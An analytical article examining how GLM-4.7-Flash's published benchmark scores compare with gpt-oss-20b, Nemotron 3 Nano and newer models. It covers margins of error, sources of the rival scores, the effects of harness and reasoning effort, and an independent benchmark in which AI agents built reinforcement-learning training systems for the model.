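A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so two equally good models will usually get somewhat different scores. If *p* is the average of the two scores (as a fraction) and *n* is the number of questions, then the gap between two equally good models should stay within this margin about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap | Margin |
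| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| AIME 25 | 30 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| GPQA (Diamond set) | 198 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | about 450 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | about 2,150 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 25.2 | 6.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 278 | 31.8 | 8.0 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 14.5 | 3.7 |

The AIME gap isn't meaningful. One question is worth 3.3 points, so a single run can score 90.0 or 93.3 but not 91.6, and both scores must be averages over several runs. The GPQA lead is about seven questions and the LiveCodeBench lead about 14 problems, both well within the margin of error. The formula for that margin is a little too strict because it is meant for models that answered separate sets of questions. These two answered the same ones, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but calculating how much more would require each model's result on every question,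 which Z.ai didn't publish.

The lead on Humanity's Last Exam is larger than the margin, but it depends on which score for gpt-oss-20b is used. The 10.9 is OpenAI's own figure. NVIDIA (2026) measured 13.76 for the same model on the text-only questions in August, which would cut the lead to 0.6 points.

GLM-4.7-Flash may also have had an advantage on two of the question-and-answer tests, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, because its training data is more recent. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss-20b, while TypingMind puts the training cutoff of GLM-4.7-Flash at April 2025. The 2025 AIME questions and answers were online by February 2025, before Z.ai stopped collecting text. So were most of the LiveCodeBench problems, if Z.ai used the usual set from August 2024 to May 2025. There's no evidence that GLM-4.7-Flash memorized any of them, and its scores on these two tests are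 not suspiciously high. But the possible advantage makes gpt-oss-20b's tie on AIME slightly more impressive than the scores alone suggest.

### Where the rivals' scores come from

Z.ai doesn't name a source for the other two models' scores. It probably took most of them from NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which came out a month before GLM-4.7-Flash and compares NVIDIA's model with the same two. All ten of their scores in the first five rows of Z.ai's table match those in NVIDIA's report.

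Some of these matches prove little. NVIDIA used developers' official scores where they existed, then scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and ran its own tests only when neither had a result. Z.ai could also have used official scores, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the same 91.7 on AIME, 71.5 on GPQA and 10.9 on Humanity's Last Exam.

The SWE-bench row is better evidence. NVIDIA marked both rivals' scores, 22.0 and 34.0, with an asterisk. It explains on the model's web page that the asterisk means it measured the score itself. A separate run by Z.ai would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same two numbers.

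Then there is the τ²-Bench row, which seems to contain a copying mistake:

| τ²-Bench average | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3 | gpt-oss-20b |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| NVIDIA's report | 49.04 | 47.70 | 47.50 |
| Z.ai's table | not included | 49.0 | 47.7 |

The scores Z.ai lists for Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b match the first two scores in NVIDIA's row, so whoever copied the row probably started one column too early. That would mean Z.ai gave Qwen3 the score of Nemotron 3 Nano, which its table leaves out, and gave gpt-oss-20b the score of Qwen3. Z.ai's scores for the two rivals are higher than NVIDIA's, by 1.3 and 0.2 points, so the error didn't help Z.ai. Z.ai hasn't confirmed where the numbers came from, but I know of no simpler explanation for why both match.

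NVIDIA's figure for gpt-oss-20b averages scores from three domains: 38.0 for airline, 54.8 for retail and 49.7 for telecom. The airline and retail scores are identical to those OpenAI reported for the original τ-Bench, an older test without the telecom domain, so NVIDIA seems to have averaged two scores from the old benchmark with one from the new.

Neither NVIDIA's report nor OpenAI's model card has BrowseComp scores, so that row must come from elsewhere. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), about a web research agent from Alibaba, lists the same 28.3 on BrowseComp, but for OpenAI's o4-mini, a larger model that OpenAI never released for download. Z.ai may have put o4-mini's score in the gpt-oss-20b column, or it may have tested gpt-oss-20b itself and got the same number by chance, which is quite possible with a single three-digit score. The 2.29 for Qwen3 corresponds to 29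 correct answers out of 1,266, so it could be the result of one full run, but its source is unclear.

The Tongyi report also weakens Z.ai's claim that GLM-4.7-Flash is the strongest model in its class, at least for web research. Alibaba's agent has 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active, like GLM-4.7-Flash, and scored 43.4 on BrowseComp, slightly above GLM-4.7-Flash's 42.8. Unlike GLM-4.7-Flash, it is specialized for this task, but the only Alibaba model in Z.ai's table is a general one that scored 2.29.

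### The 34.0 on SWE-bench Verified

For a coding model, the table's most important claim is that GLM-4.7-Flash scores 59.2 on SWE-bench Verified and gpt-oss-20b scores 34.0. NVIDIA measured the 34.0 in OpenHands, an open-source agent harness. OpenAI reports 60.7 for gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort. Against that score, GLM-4.7-Flash would trail by 1.5 points instead of leading by 25.2.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a high score. It used its own tools and only the 477 of 500 tasks that ran reliably on its systems. Omitting the other 23 can't have changed the score much. It would have been 57.9 if gpt-oss-20b had failed them all and 62.5 if it had solved them all.

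*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports an independent reproduction of the result. Mavrin got 60.4% at high effort, with a 95% confidence interval from 56.2% to 64.8%, and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with OpenAI's 53.2%. At high effort, Mavrin reran any attempt that overflowed the model's context window until the agent reached a final answer. A user who didn't do the same would get a somewhat lower score.

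Even NVIDIA's own figure has changed. In August 2026, NVIDIA published new measurements of several small models and gave gpt-oss-20b 52.44.

| Tester | Harness | Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-20b |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | its own | low | 37.4 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | its own | medium | 53.2 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | its own | high | 60.7 |
| NVIDIA, December 2025 | OpenHands | not given | 34.0 |
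| Mavrin, April 2026 | built for gpt-oss | medium | 53.3 |
| Mavrin, April 2026 | built for gpt-oss | high | 60.4 |
| NVIDIA, August 2026 | NVIDIA's test software | not given | 52.4 |

The 34.0 is the lowest of the seven scores, below even OpenAI's at low effort. It shows how gpt-oss-20b performed in one harness, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. Z.ai's 59.2 for GLM-4.7-Flash is also a developer's own score, presumably from a setup that suits the model, so it is fairer to compare it with OpenAI's 60.7 for gpt-oss-20b. By the formula above, telling those two scores apart would take about 8,000 tasks. By the developers' figures, then, the models are tied on this benchmark, though GLM-4.7-Flash scored only 33 of 100 in a later independent test.

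### How the harness changes the score

A harness determines which tools the model gets, how to describe them, what to do with a malformed call and when to stop an unsuccessful attempt. Developers train their models with particular tools and a particular message format, and a model can do much worse with others.

Mavrin found in the public logs of gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b, that the model had called a file-editing tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. OpenAI had evidently trained the model to edit files that way, so it kept calling the missing tool and getting errors. The model scored 26% on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, compared with 62.4% in OpenAI's model card.

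To find out which other tools gpt-oss-20b expected, Mavrin gave it 651 pieces of reasoning from old agent logs, without defining any tools, and recorded what it tried to call. It most often tried to run a shell command, list a directory or apply a patch. When Mavrin then asked it to describe its tools, it named more than 170, most of them made up, so Mavrin kept only those it also called in practice.

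The message format was the other possible cause. OpenAI trained both models on a format called harmony, which puts reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. Most inference engines convert harmony to the more common Chat Completions format and back, which can lose information. Mavrin's harness skips the conversion. Because the experiment changed the tools and the format together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

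Small changes to the prompt also mattered. OpenAI's instructions put the tool definitions in the developer message, but the model didn't call the tools reliably until Mavrin moved them to the system message, which comes first. When asked to explore a project, the model made a directory call 98.6% of the time if a directory tool was defined and 29.4% of the time if it wasn't.

Other models' scores also vary with the harness, but less. In NVIDIA's tests, its larger Nemotron 3 Super scored 60.5 in OpenHands, 59.2 in OpenCode and 53.7 in OpenAI's Codex. In the same tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 41.9 in OpenHands, about 20 points below OpenAI's figure. Mavrin lists Devstral Small 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, at 68.0% in Mistral's harness and 56.4% on the public leaderboard. So a gap of 5 or 10 points between scores from different harnesses may have nothing to do with the models.

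### Reasoning effort

Users of gpt-oss-20b can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which changes how much it writes before answering. OpenAI's scores show how much this matters:

| Effort | AIME 25 | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | SWE-bench Verified |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Low | 37.1 | 56.8 | 4.2 | 37.4 |
| Medium | 72.1 | 66.0 | 7.0 | 53.2 |
| High | 91.7 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 60.7 |

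Z.ai's table uses gpt-oss-20b's high-effort scores for AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which favors gpt-oss-20b. Someone who runs it at medium effort to save time would find GLM-4.7-Flash ahead by almost 20 points on AIME, 9 on GPQA and 6 on SWE-bench Verified. But GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning can only be turned on or off, and Z.ai hasn't published how many tokens the model used on these tests. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem. If GLM-4.7-Flash uses about as many, high effort is the right comparison.

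OpenAI's scores for the first three tests in this table are without tools. With tools and high effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7 on AIME, 74.2 on GPQA and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Z.ai gives no separate scores with tools for GLM-4.7-Flash.

### Z.ai's test settings

The model card lists these settings for GLM-4.7-Flash:

| Test | Temperature | Top-p | Maximum output, in tokens |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
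| Most tests | 1.0 | 0.95 | 131,072 |
| SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench | 0.7 | 1.0 | 16,384 |
| τ²-Bench | 0 | not given | 16,384 |

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Z.ai also asks for Preserved Thinking on τ²-Bench and Terminal Bench 2, a test of command-line work, although the table has no Terminal Bench score.

These settings aren't enough to repeat the tests. For SWE-bench Verified, Z.ai doesn't name the harness, the tools, the step limit or the number of runs. For BrowseComp, it doesn't name the search engine or describe how the model read web pages. Users on Z.ai's Hugging Face page have asked for the τ²-Bench code and for the best LiveCodeBench settings.

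Z.ai disclosed two changes to τ²-Bench, both of which probably raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score. In the retail and telecom domains, it gave the simulated customers an extra prompt because they sometimes end a conversation too early, which makes the agent fail even if it has made no mistake. In the airline domain, it applied corrections that Anthropic had proposed when it released Claude Opus 4.5. Both changes are sensible, but if Z.ai copied the rivals' scores from NVIDIA's report, the rivals were tested without them.

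The repairs probably don't account for the whole gap. Even if the airline corrections had let gpt-oss-20b solve every airline task, its average would rise from 47.5 to 68.2, still 11 points behind GLM-4.7-Flash. To match it, gpt-oss-20b would also have to gain an average of 17 points in each of the other two domains. GLM-4.7-Flash is therefore probably better at this kind of work, though by an unknown amount.

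Z.ai's case against gpt-oss-20b is therefore weaker than six wins out of seven suggests. The models are about level on mathematics, science questions, contest programming and, by their developers' scores, software repair. GLM-4.7-Flash seems to be ahead in customer service tasks, and perhaps in web research if the 28.3 is in fact gpt-oss-20b's score.

### The missing competitor, Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA has published a Nemotron 3 Nano score for every row of Z.ai's table:

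| Benchmark | GLM-4.7-Flash, by Z.ai | Nemotron 3 Nano, by NVIDIA | Difference |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| AIME 25 | 91.6 | 89.1 | +2.5 |
| GPQA | 75.2 | 73.0 | +2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.0 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.4 | 10.6 | +3.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.2 | 38.8 | +20.4 |
| τ²-Bench | 79.5 | 49.0 | +30.5 |
| BrowseComp | 42.8 | 13.7 | +29.1 |

Nemotron's BrowseComp score is from NVIDIA's August 2026 tests, and its other scores are from NVIDIA's December 2025 report. If Z.ai had included Nemotron in the table, GLM-4.7-Flash would have lost its lead in one row, LiveCodeBench, where the difference could be due to chance. Its leads over Nemotron on AIME and GPQA are also too small to be meaningful.

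GLM-4.7-Flash's 20-point lead over Nemotron 3 Nano in software repair is more believable than its lead over gpt-oss-20b. NVIDIA chose the harness for its own model, so it had an incentive to pick one in which Nemotron did well, and Nemotron scored even lower in NVIDIA's August tests, at 34.1. On this benchmark, NVIDIA had Nemotron almost 5 points ahead of gpt-oss-20b in December and 18 points behind it in August, although neither model's weights had changed.

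Z.ai's table also leaves out long documents, following precise instructions and several other skills that NVIDIA's report covers. On the long-context reasoning test from Artificial Analysis, where GLM-4.7-Flash scored 35%, *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists 35.9 for NVIDIA's model, 34.0 for gpt-oss-20b and 59.0 for Qwen3. A long-context row would have shown Qwen3, Alibaba's older model, far ahead of the other three.

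### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Some conditions should be the same for every model:

- the tasks, the scoring, and the number of attempts and reruns
- the limits on steps, time and total tokens
- for τ²-Bench, the simulated customer and all corrections to the test
- for BrowseComp, the search engine and the tools for reading pages

Choosing a harness is harder, because using the same one for every model favors those trained with similar tools. For example, OpenAI asks developers to remove the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, while Z.ai recommends keeping it for agent work, so any single rule would go against one company's advice. A tester could run each model twice, once in a common harness and once with the tools, format and sampling settings that its developer recommends. The first result would be more useful to someone who already has a favorite coding program,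 and the second to someone willing to choose a program to suit the model.

For home users, the test should also use copies of the models that fit on the same machine, because Z.ai presumably tested GLM-4.7-Flash uncompressed.

NVIDIA's August 2026 tests meet many of these conditions, but they did not include GLM-4.7-Flash. According to Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*, which reproduces NVIDIA's model card, NVIDIA measured all the models under the same setup and published the prompts, settings and scoring rules. On SWE-bench Verified, Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.6 35B A3B scored 70.1 and Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B scored 57.4, compared with 52.4 for gpt-oss-20b.

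## What others measured, and how the model was trained further

In an independent test published in November 2026, GLM-4.7-Flash fixed 33 of 100 software issues from SWE-bench Verified (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, *SINGULARITY-BENCH*). Z.ai reports a score of 59.2% on that benchmark. The independent test provided the baseline for a larger experiment, which gave AI agents 12 hours to train the model to program better.

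They ran the model in SGLang, months after programmers had repaired llama.cpp and vLLM, so the faults of January can't explain the low score.

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training agents from Microsoft Research and two universities, also lists Z.ai's 59.2 in a comparison table. The table almost certainly repeats Z.ai's result rather than reporting a second measurement. The score matches to the decimal, the harness is left blank for this model, and the source cited for the number is a publication from 2025, before the model existed.

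### Why 33 and not 59

A sample of 100 tasks gives only a rough estimate:

standard error = √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100) = 0.047

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.047 = 0.092

The model's success rate under these conditions was therefore probably between 24% and 42%. Chance can't account for a gap of 26 points, and the sample was stratified, which makes an unusually hard selection less likely. The test conditions are a better explanation:

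| | Z.ai | Zhou and colleagues |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Harness | not named | mini-swe-agent |
| Maximum output, in tokens | 16,384 | 8,192 per call |
| Context limit, in tokens | not given | 65,536 |
| Time limit per task | not given | 50 minutes |

In 24 of the 100 attempts, the model reached its 8,192-token output limit at least once without producing a tool call. Without the limit, the score would have been at most 57, which assumes that all 24 attempts failed because of it and would otherwise have succeeded. The limit's actual effect was probably much smaller, since some of those attempts may have failed anyway or succeeded despite the interruption.

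The context limit is less than a third of the model's maximum. Trained versions of the model made 113 to 119 tool calls per task on average, which leaves fewer than 600 tokens per call, including its reasoning and result. The untrained model may have made fewer calls, but a long attempt could still reach the limit.

The harness could have lowered the score even more. mini-swe-agent is a small program that offers little beyond a command line. Peng and colleagues measured how well a model performs in a harness it wasn't trained on. They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking for each of two harnesses, using about 12,000 successful attempts that a stronger model had made in that harness, then tested both copies in both harnesses. The table gives their scores on SWE-bench Verified.

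| Harness used in training | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

A mismatch lowered the score by 26 points in one harness and 39 in the other. These copies were trained in a single harness, so they probably depended on it more than GLM-4.7-Flash depends on any one harness. Still, the example shows that a harness can account for a gap as large as the one between 33 and 59.

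Two results give some evidence against blaming mini-swe-agent itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a slightly larger model from Alibaba, scored 61.4 in mini-swe-agent before any extra training. Z.ai's large GLM-4.7 came second of seven models in the same harness on another set of software issues, SWE-rebench V2, so the harness's command-line style isn't new to Z.ai's models. The tighter limits and the model's own weaknesses probably explain part of the gap too.

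The score of 33 is most useful as a baseline for versions of the model run under the same conditions. It is a poor estimate of what the model can do in a harness that suits it, just as the 34.0 in Z.ai's table was a poor estimate for gpt-oss-20b.

### Twelve hours on four GPUs

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* has six tasks, each covering one layer of building an AI agent, from training a language model from scratch to managing a cluster of servers. One task is to train GLM-4.7-Flash with reinforcement learning (RL). Zhou and colleagues tested 11 agents, made from seven models and two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

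Each agent had one machine with four NVIDIA GB300 graphics processors, no internet access and a minimal RL framework. It had 12 hours to build a working training system, run it, and submit the improved weights. There were 655 command-line tasks for practice, each with its own tests. The rules allowed only RL and forbade training the model to imitate a stronger model's answers.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran Miles, an open-source RL framework whose developers had already published a recipe for this model. With their settings, one round of Miles works like this:

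1. The program picks four tasks and starts eight attempts at each, 32 in total. Every attempt gets its own sandbox, an isolated container where commands can't damage anything outside.
2. In each sandbox, the model writes a command, mini-swe-agent runs it, and the output goes back to the model. This continues until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit.
3. The task's tests run on the result and determine the reward.
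4. The program compares each attempt with the other seven at the same task and computes its advantage.
5. Training uses the advantages to update the weights. The inference engine loads the new weights, and the next round begins.

The method is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It computes the advantage as in Z.ai's recipe for GLM-4.5, but usually also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With that division, if two of eight attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 instead of 0.75, and each failure gets −0.58 instead of −0.25.

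Training then increases this quantity for each token the model wrote:

the smaller of *r* × *A* and clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.28) × *A*

Here *A* is the advantage and *r* is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits *r* to between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token from a successful attempt has become 28% more likely, raising its probability further in that round brings no gain. This keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting from its original behavior.

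Miles made 108 updates in 12 hours, about one every seven minutes. Each update used four tasks, so the updates covered at most 432 of the 655 practice tasks.

### What the trained versions could do

Zhou and colleagues tested every trained version on 73 more command-line tasks and on the 100 SWE-bench tasks. The agents could use the 73 tasks to check their progress but not for training, and they never saw the SWE-bench tasks. The final score is the average of the two success rates. The untrained model solved 32 of the 73 command-line tasks and 33 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks, so its score is 0.384.

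The table shows the most important results. Some task counts come directly from the paper, and the others are calculated from its averages.

| Who built the training system | Command-line tasks, of 73 | SWE-bench tasks, of 100 | Score |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Nobody (untrained model) | 32 | 33 | 0.384 |
| Human programmers (Miles) | 48 | 42 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 45 | 45 | 0.533 |
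| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 46 | 43 | 0.530 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 50 | 35 | 0.517 |
| MiniMax M3 in Codex | 20 | 9 | 0.182 |

The Miles recipe added 0.155, and the system that Opus 5.5 built came within 0.006 of it. To find out which differences were real, Zhou and colleagues looked only at tasks that one version solved and the other didn't. If two versions are equally good, each such task is equally likely to have been solved by either one. The Miles version solved 37 tasks that the untrained model didn't, and the untrained model solved 12 that the Miles version didn't. A gap at least this large would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries. The Miles and Opus 5.5 versions each solved 18 tasks that the other didn't.

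The improvement is less certain for software repair alone. The Miles version solved nine more SWE-bench tasks than the untrained model, but with 100 tasks per model, the margin of error for such a difference is about 13, or somewhat less because both versions were given the same tasks. The practice tasks were command-line jobs, so part of what the model learned may not help with GitHub issues. The clearest example is Opus 5's version, which solved the most command-line tasks of any version, 18 more than the untrained model, but only two more SWE-bench tasks.

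It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from better programming. RL rewards anything that helps the model pass more tests, including adapting to the mini-swe-agent harness and finishing its reasoning within 8,192 tokens. The gain might be smaller in another harness, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

Training also made the model slower to finish. In Opus 5's measurements, the average number of turns per task rose from 19.4 to 29.6 after training. In Opus 5.5's run, the share of attempts with more than 60 turns rose from 2.7% to 12.6%. On the command-line tests, which had a ten-minute limit, the untrained model never ran out of time, while most trained versions did on 4 to 22 of the 73 tasks. A trained version run at home would probably solve more tasks but take longer on each.

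Experts could do better than the Miles result. Zhou and colleagues moved the recipe from eight H200 processors to four GB300s, replaced its usual harness with mini-swe-agent, and turned off training of the draft layer because the agents weren't allowed to do it. The agents matched this adapted recipe under one time limit, but that is still a lot to build in 12 hours without internet access. The models' own tokens cost $62 for Opus 5.5 and $11 for GPT-6.1 Sol, excluding the graphics processors.

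### Why most of the systems failed

The other seven agents, all built on open-weight models, scored between 0.392 and 0.442, too close to 0.384 to count as an improvement. Most of their systems could run the model on practice tasks but had difficulty turning the attempts into lasting changes.

Several systems barely trained the model. One made a single update, and its export program left the trained experts out of the submitted weights. Others stopped after two, three or four updates. An agent based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ended its session after an hour and a half.

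Rounding caused a less obvious failure. A bf16 number has only two or three significant digits, and near 0.01, neighboring values are about 0.00006 apart. If an update changes a weight of 0.01 by 0.000001, the result rounds back to the old value, so repeated updates of that size never move the weight. A training system can avoid this by keeping a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, where the small changes add up. After about 30 changes in the same direction, the bf16 value moves too. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both used this method, while Opus 5 made the updates larger. One of the systems built by Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, restarted each round from a bf16 copy and lost nearly everything it had learned.

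The three successful agents also corrected for a mismatch between the inference engine, which generates the attempts, and the training program, which updates the model using them. Their arithmetic differs slightly, so they give the same token different probabilities. The agents measured differences of roughly 4% to 7% per token. Without a correction, the training program treats the tokens as if they had been sampled with its own probabilities instead of the inference engine's. Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 multiplied each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a maximum. GPT-6.1 Sol's system rejected an update if the mismatch was too large.

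Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each chose to train only about 1.5 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters, those in attention, the shared experts and the dense first layer. They left the routed experts and the router unchanged. The trained weights take up about 3 gigabytes in bf16, compared with 60 for the whole model, so Opus 5.5's system could send new weights to the inference engine in under a second. Opus 5 trained all the parameters, and each transfer took about 21 seconds. All three methods worked about equally well, which suggests that the parts every token passes through have enough capacity for this kind of learning.

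Opus 5.5 also saved time by using three processors to run attempts and one to train, so neither job had to wait for the other. It saved more time by starting with four attempts per task and adding four more only if some had passed and some had failed. Extra attempts at the other tasks would probably have taught the model nothing.

MiniMax M3's training system in Codex harmed the model most. A sandbox identification error canceled 224 of 455 attempts, and the system then labeled some of the canceled attempts as failures. Its training texts joined the model's turns but left out the tool outputs between them, so the model was trained to continue without seeing any results. The system made 72 updates at a high learning rate, using attempts almost exclusively from the untrained model. Afterward, the model hit the output limit without a tool call in 74 of the 100 SWE-bench attempts, up from 24.

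### Why researchers choose this model

Zhou and colleagues give no reason for picking GLM-4.7-Flash, but its size is an obvious advantage. A common way of training all of a model's parameters takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the weight, its gradient, a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages. For 30 billion parameters, that is about 480 gigabytes, which fits on one machine with four GB300s. The large GLM-4.7 would need nearly 5,700 gigabytes. With only 1.5 billion parameters in training, the total falls to about 80 gigabytes, little enough for Opus 5.5 to put the whole training program on one processor.

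Most of the time in RL goes to generating attempts, so the speed from having few active parameters also matters. The MIT license lets researchers publish the result.

A model for RL experiments also has to be neither too weak nor too strong. If it solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts give mixed results is:

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is 98% for a task the model solves 40% of the time, but only 34% for a task it solves 5% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other two thirds of the groups. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 44% of the command-line test tasks before training. Its success rate varied a lot between tasks, but it succeeded often enough to learn and had plenty of room to improve.

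### Learning from stronger models first

Peng and colleagues got much larger gains from a longer training recipe. They trained Alibaba's models, not Z.ai's, but one was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the similarly sized model that Z.ai's table compares with GLM-4.7-Flash.

The further training began with imitation of about 107,000 recorded attempts by two larger models. These included about 32,500 failed attempts, which most researchers discard. For each failed attempt, a larger model estimated afterward how likely success had been at every step. Training used only the stretches of these attempts where the estimate rose, such as finding the right file before making a bad edit. When two training sets each had 32,000 successful attempts, adding these stretches to one raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.3 to 61.2.

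The second stage was reinforcement learning with balanced groups. For each task, the system generated 16 attempts and selected eight, including three to five successful ones when possible, so that most updates compared successes with failures.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Before extra training | 22.0 | not given |
| After imitation | 62.1 | 64.3 |
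| After imitation and RL | not given | 67.5 |

Peng and colleagues describe this as a gain of 45.5 points, from 22.0 to 67.5, but the two scores come from different harnesses. In OpenHands alone, imitation still added 40 points without changing the model's size or design. Alibaba's model trails GLM-4.7-Flash by 37 points in Z.ai's table but leads it by 8 after this training, so Z.ai's advantage on this benchmark probably came mostly from training rather than architecture.

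The same recipe might help GLM-4.7-Flash less, since Z.ai had presumably already trained it on a lot of agent work. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was also stronger to begin with, improved from 61.4 to 69.7 with RL. Its score reached 73.0 when it made six attempts at each task and a separate small model picked the most promising one. That method takes about six times as much computation, which is a lot for a home computer.

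### Models of similar size in late 2026

By the end of 2026, GLM-4.7-Flash was no longer the strongest model of about 30 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April, also has about 3 billion active parameters, though its weights take up about 15% more memory in bf16. In NVIDIA's August tests, it scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than Z.ai reported for GLM-4.7-Flash, but the two scores come from different setups. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B scored within 2 points of Z.ai's figure in the same tests, so a different harness could easily change the order of Gemma and GLM-4.7-Flash.

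*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a competing dense model for agent work on home hardware, which Meta released on October 26. Meta trained it to reproduce the outputs of its much larger Muse Spark, and compares it with two other dense models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B. GLM-4.7-Flash has scores on four of the same tests, three from Z.ai and the long-context one from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | GLM-4.7-Flash | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
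| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.2 | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| GPQA | 75.2 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.4 | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
| Long-context reasoning | 35 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 73.3 |

GLM-4.7-Flash ranks last in every row. Its 8-point gap to Muse Glimmer on GPQA is barely larger than the margin of error, and differences in harness could explain much of the gap on SWE-bench. But neither is likely to explain the 45-point long-context gap, which matters for agents because their contexts grow with every step.

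The dense models score higher but run more slowly. Muse Glimmer uses about 26.5 billion parameters for each token, or around 13 gigabytes at 4 bits, while a 4-bit copy of GLM-4.7-Flash uses about 2.5 gigabytes. On a card that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second, this limits Muse Glimmer to about 75 tokens per second and GLM-4.7-Flash to about 400, ignoring the KV cache and any drafting of tokens ahead. Someone with a slow machine, or with most of the model in ordinary memory, may still prefer GLM-4.7-Flash.

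Meta considered a mixture of experts but chose a dense design. It trained small test models of both kinds and projected the results to the largest model that would fit into 32 gigabytes. For the same memory, the dense design made 2 to 2.5 times better use of the training computation. Comparing the designs at equal memory favors dense models, because a mixture of experts uses extra memory to reduce the work per token. For a user with spare memory and a slow processor, the main limit is computation rather than memory.

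Meta also tried a simplified form of multi-head latent attention, the method GLM-4.7-Flash uses to shrink its cache, and found that it did worse than grouped-query attention on long-context tests such as RULER. Meta tested its own variant in only some of the layers, so the result doesn't show that Z.ai chose badly. Muse Glimmer instead keeps its cache small by having most layers attend to only the last 2,048 tokens and the rest store only two keys and two values per token. Based on its published dimensions, its cache grows by at most about 18 kilobytes per token, a third of the figure for GLM-4.7-Flash.

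### GLM-5.3-Flash is no replacement

GLM-5.3-Flash shares the "Flash" name but has 320 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GLM-4.7-Flash. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists 18 billion of them as active, while Zhou and colleagues give 17 billion. Even at an average of 2.5 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 100 gigabytes, four times the memory of a 24-gigabyte card. Instead of full attention, its layers alternate between two kinds that need less computation, one of which reads only selected earlier tokens.

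*SINGULARITY-BENCH* also includes GLM-5.3-Flash, in a task where agents build an inference engine for it on four GB300s. For the training task, Zhou and colleagues chose the older GLM-4.7-Flash, then ten months old. The October energy study also includes both models. This suggests that Z.ai hadn't released a newer model of about 30 billion parameters by the fall of 2026, and that GLM-4.7-Flash users who want a newer model of that size have to switch to another company's.
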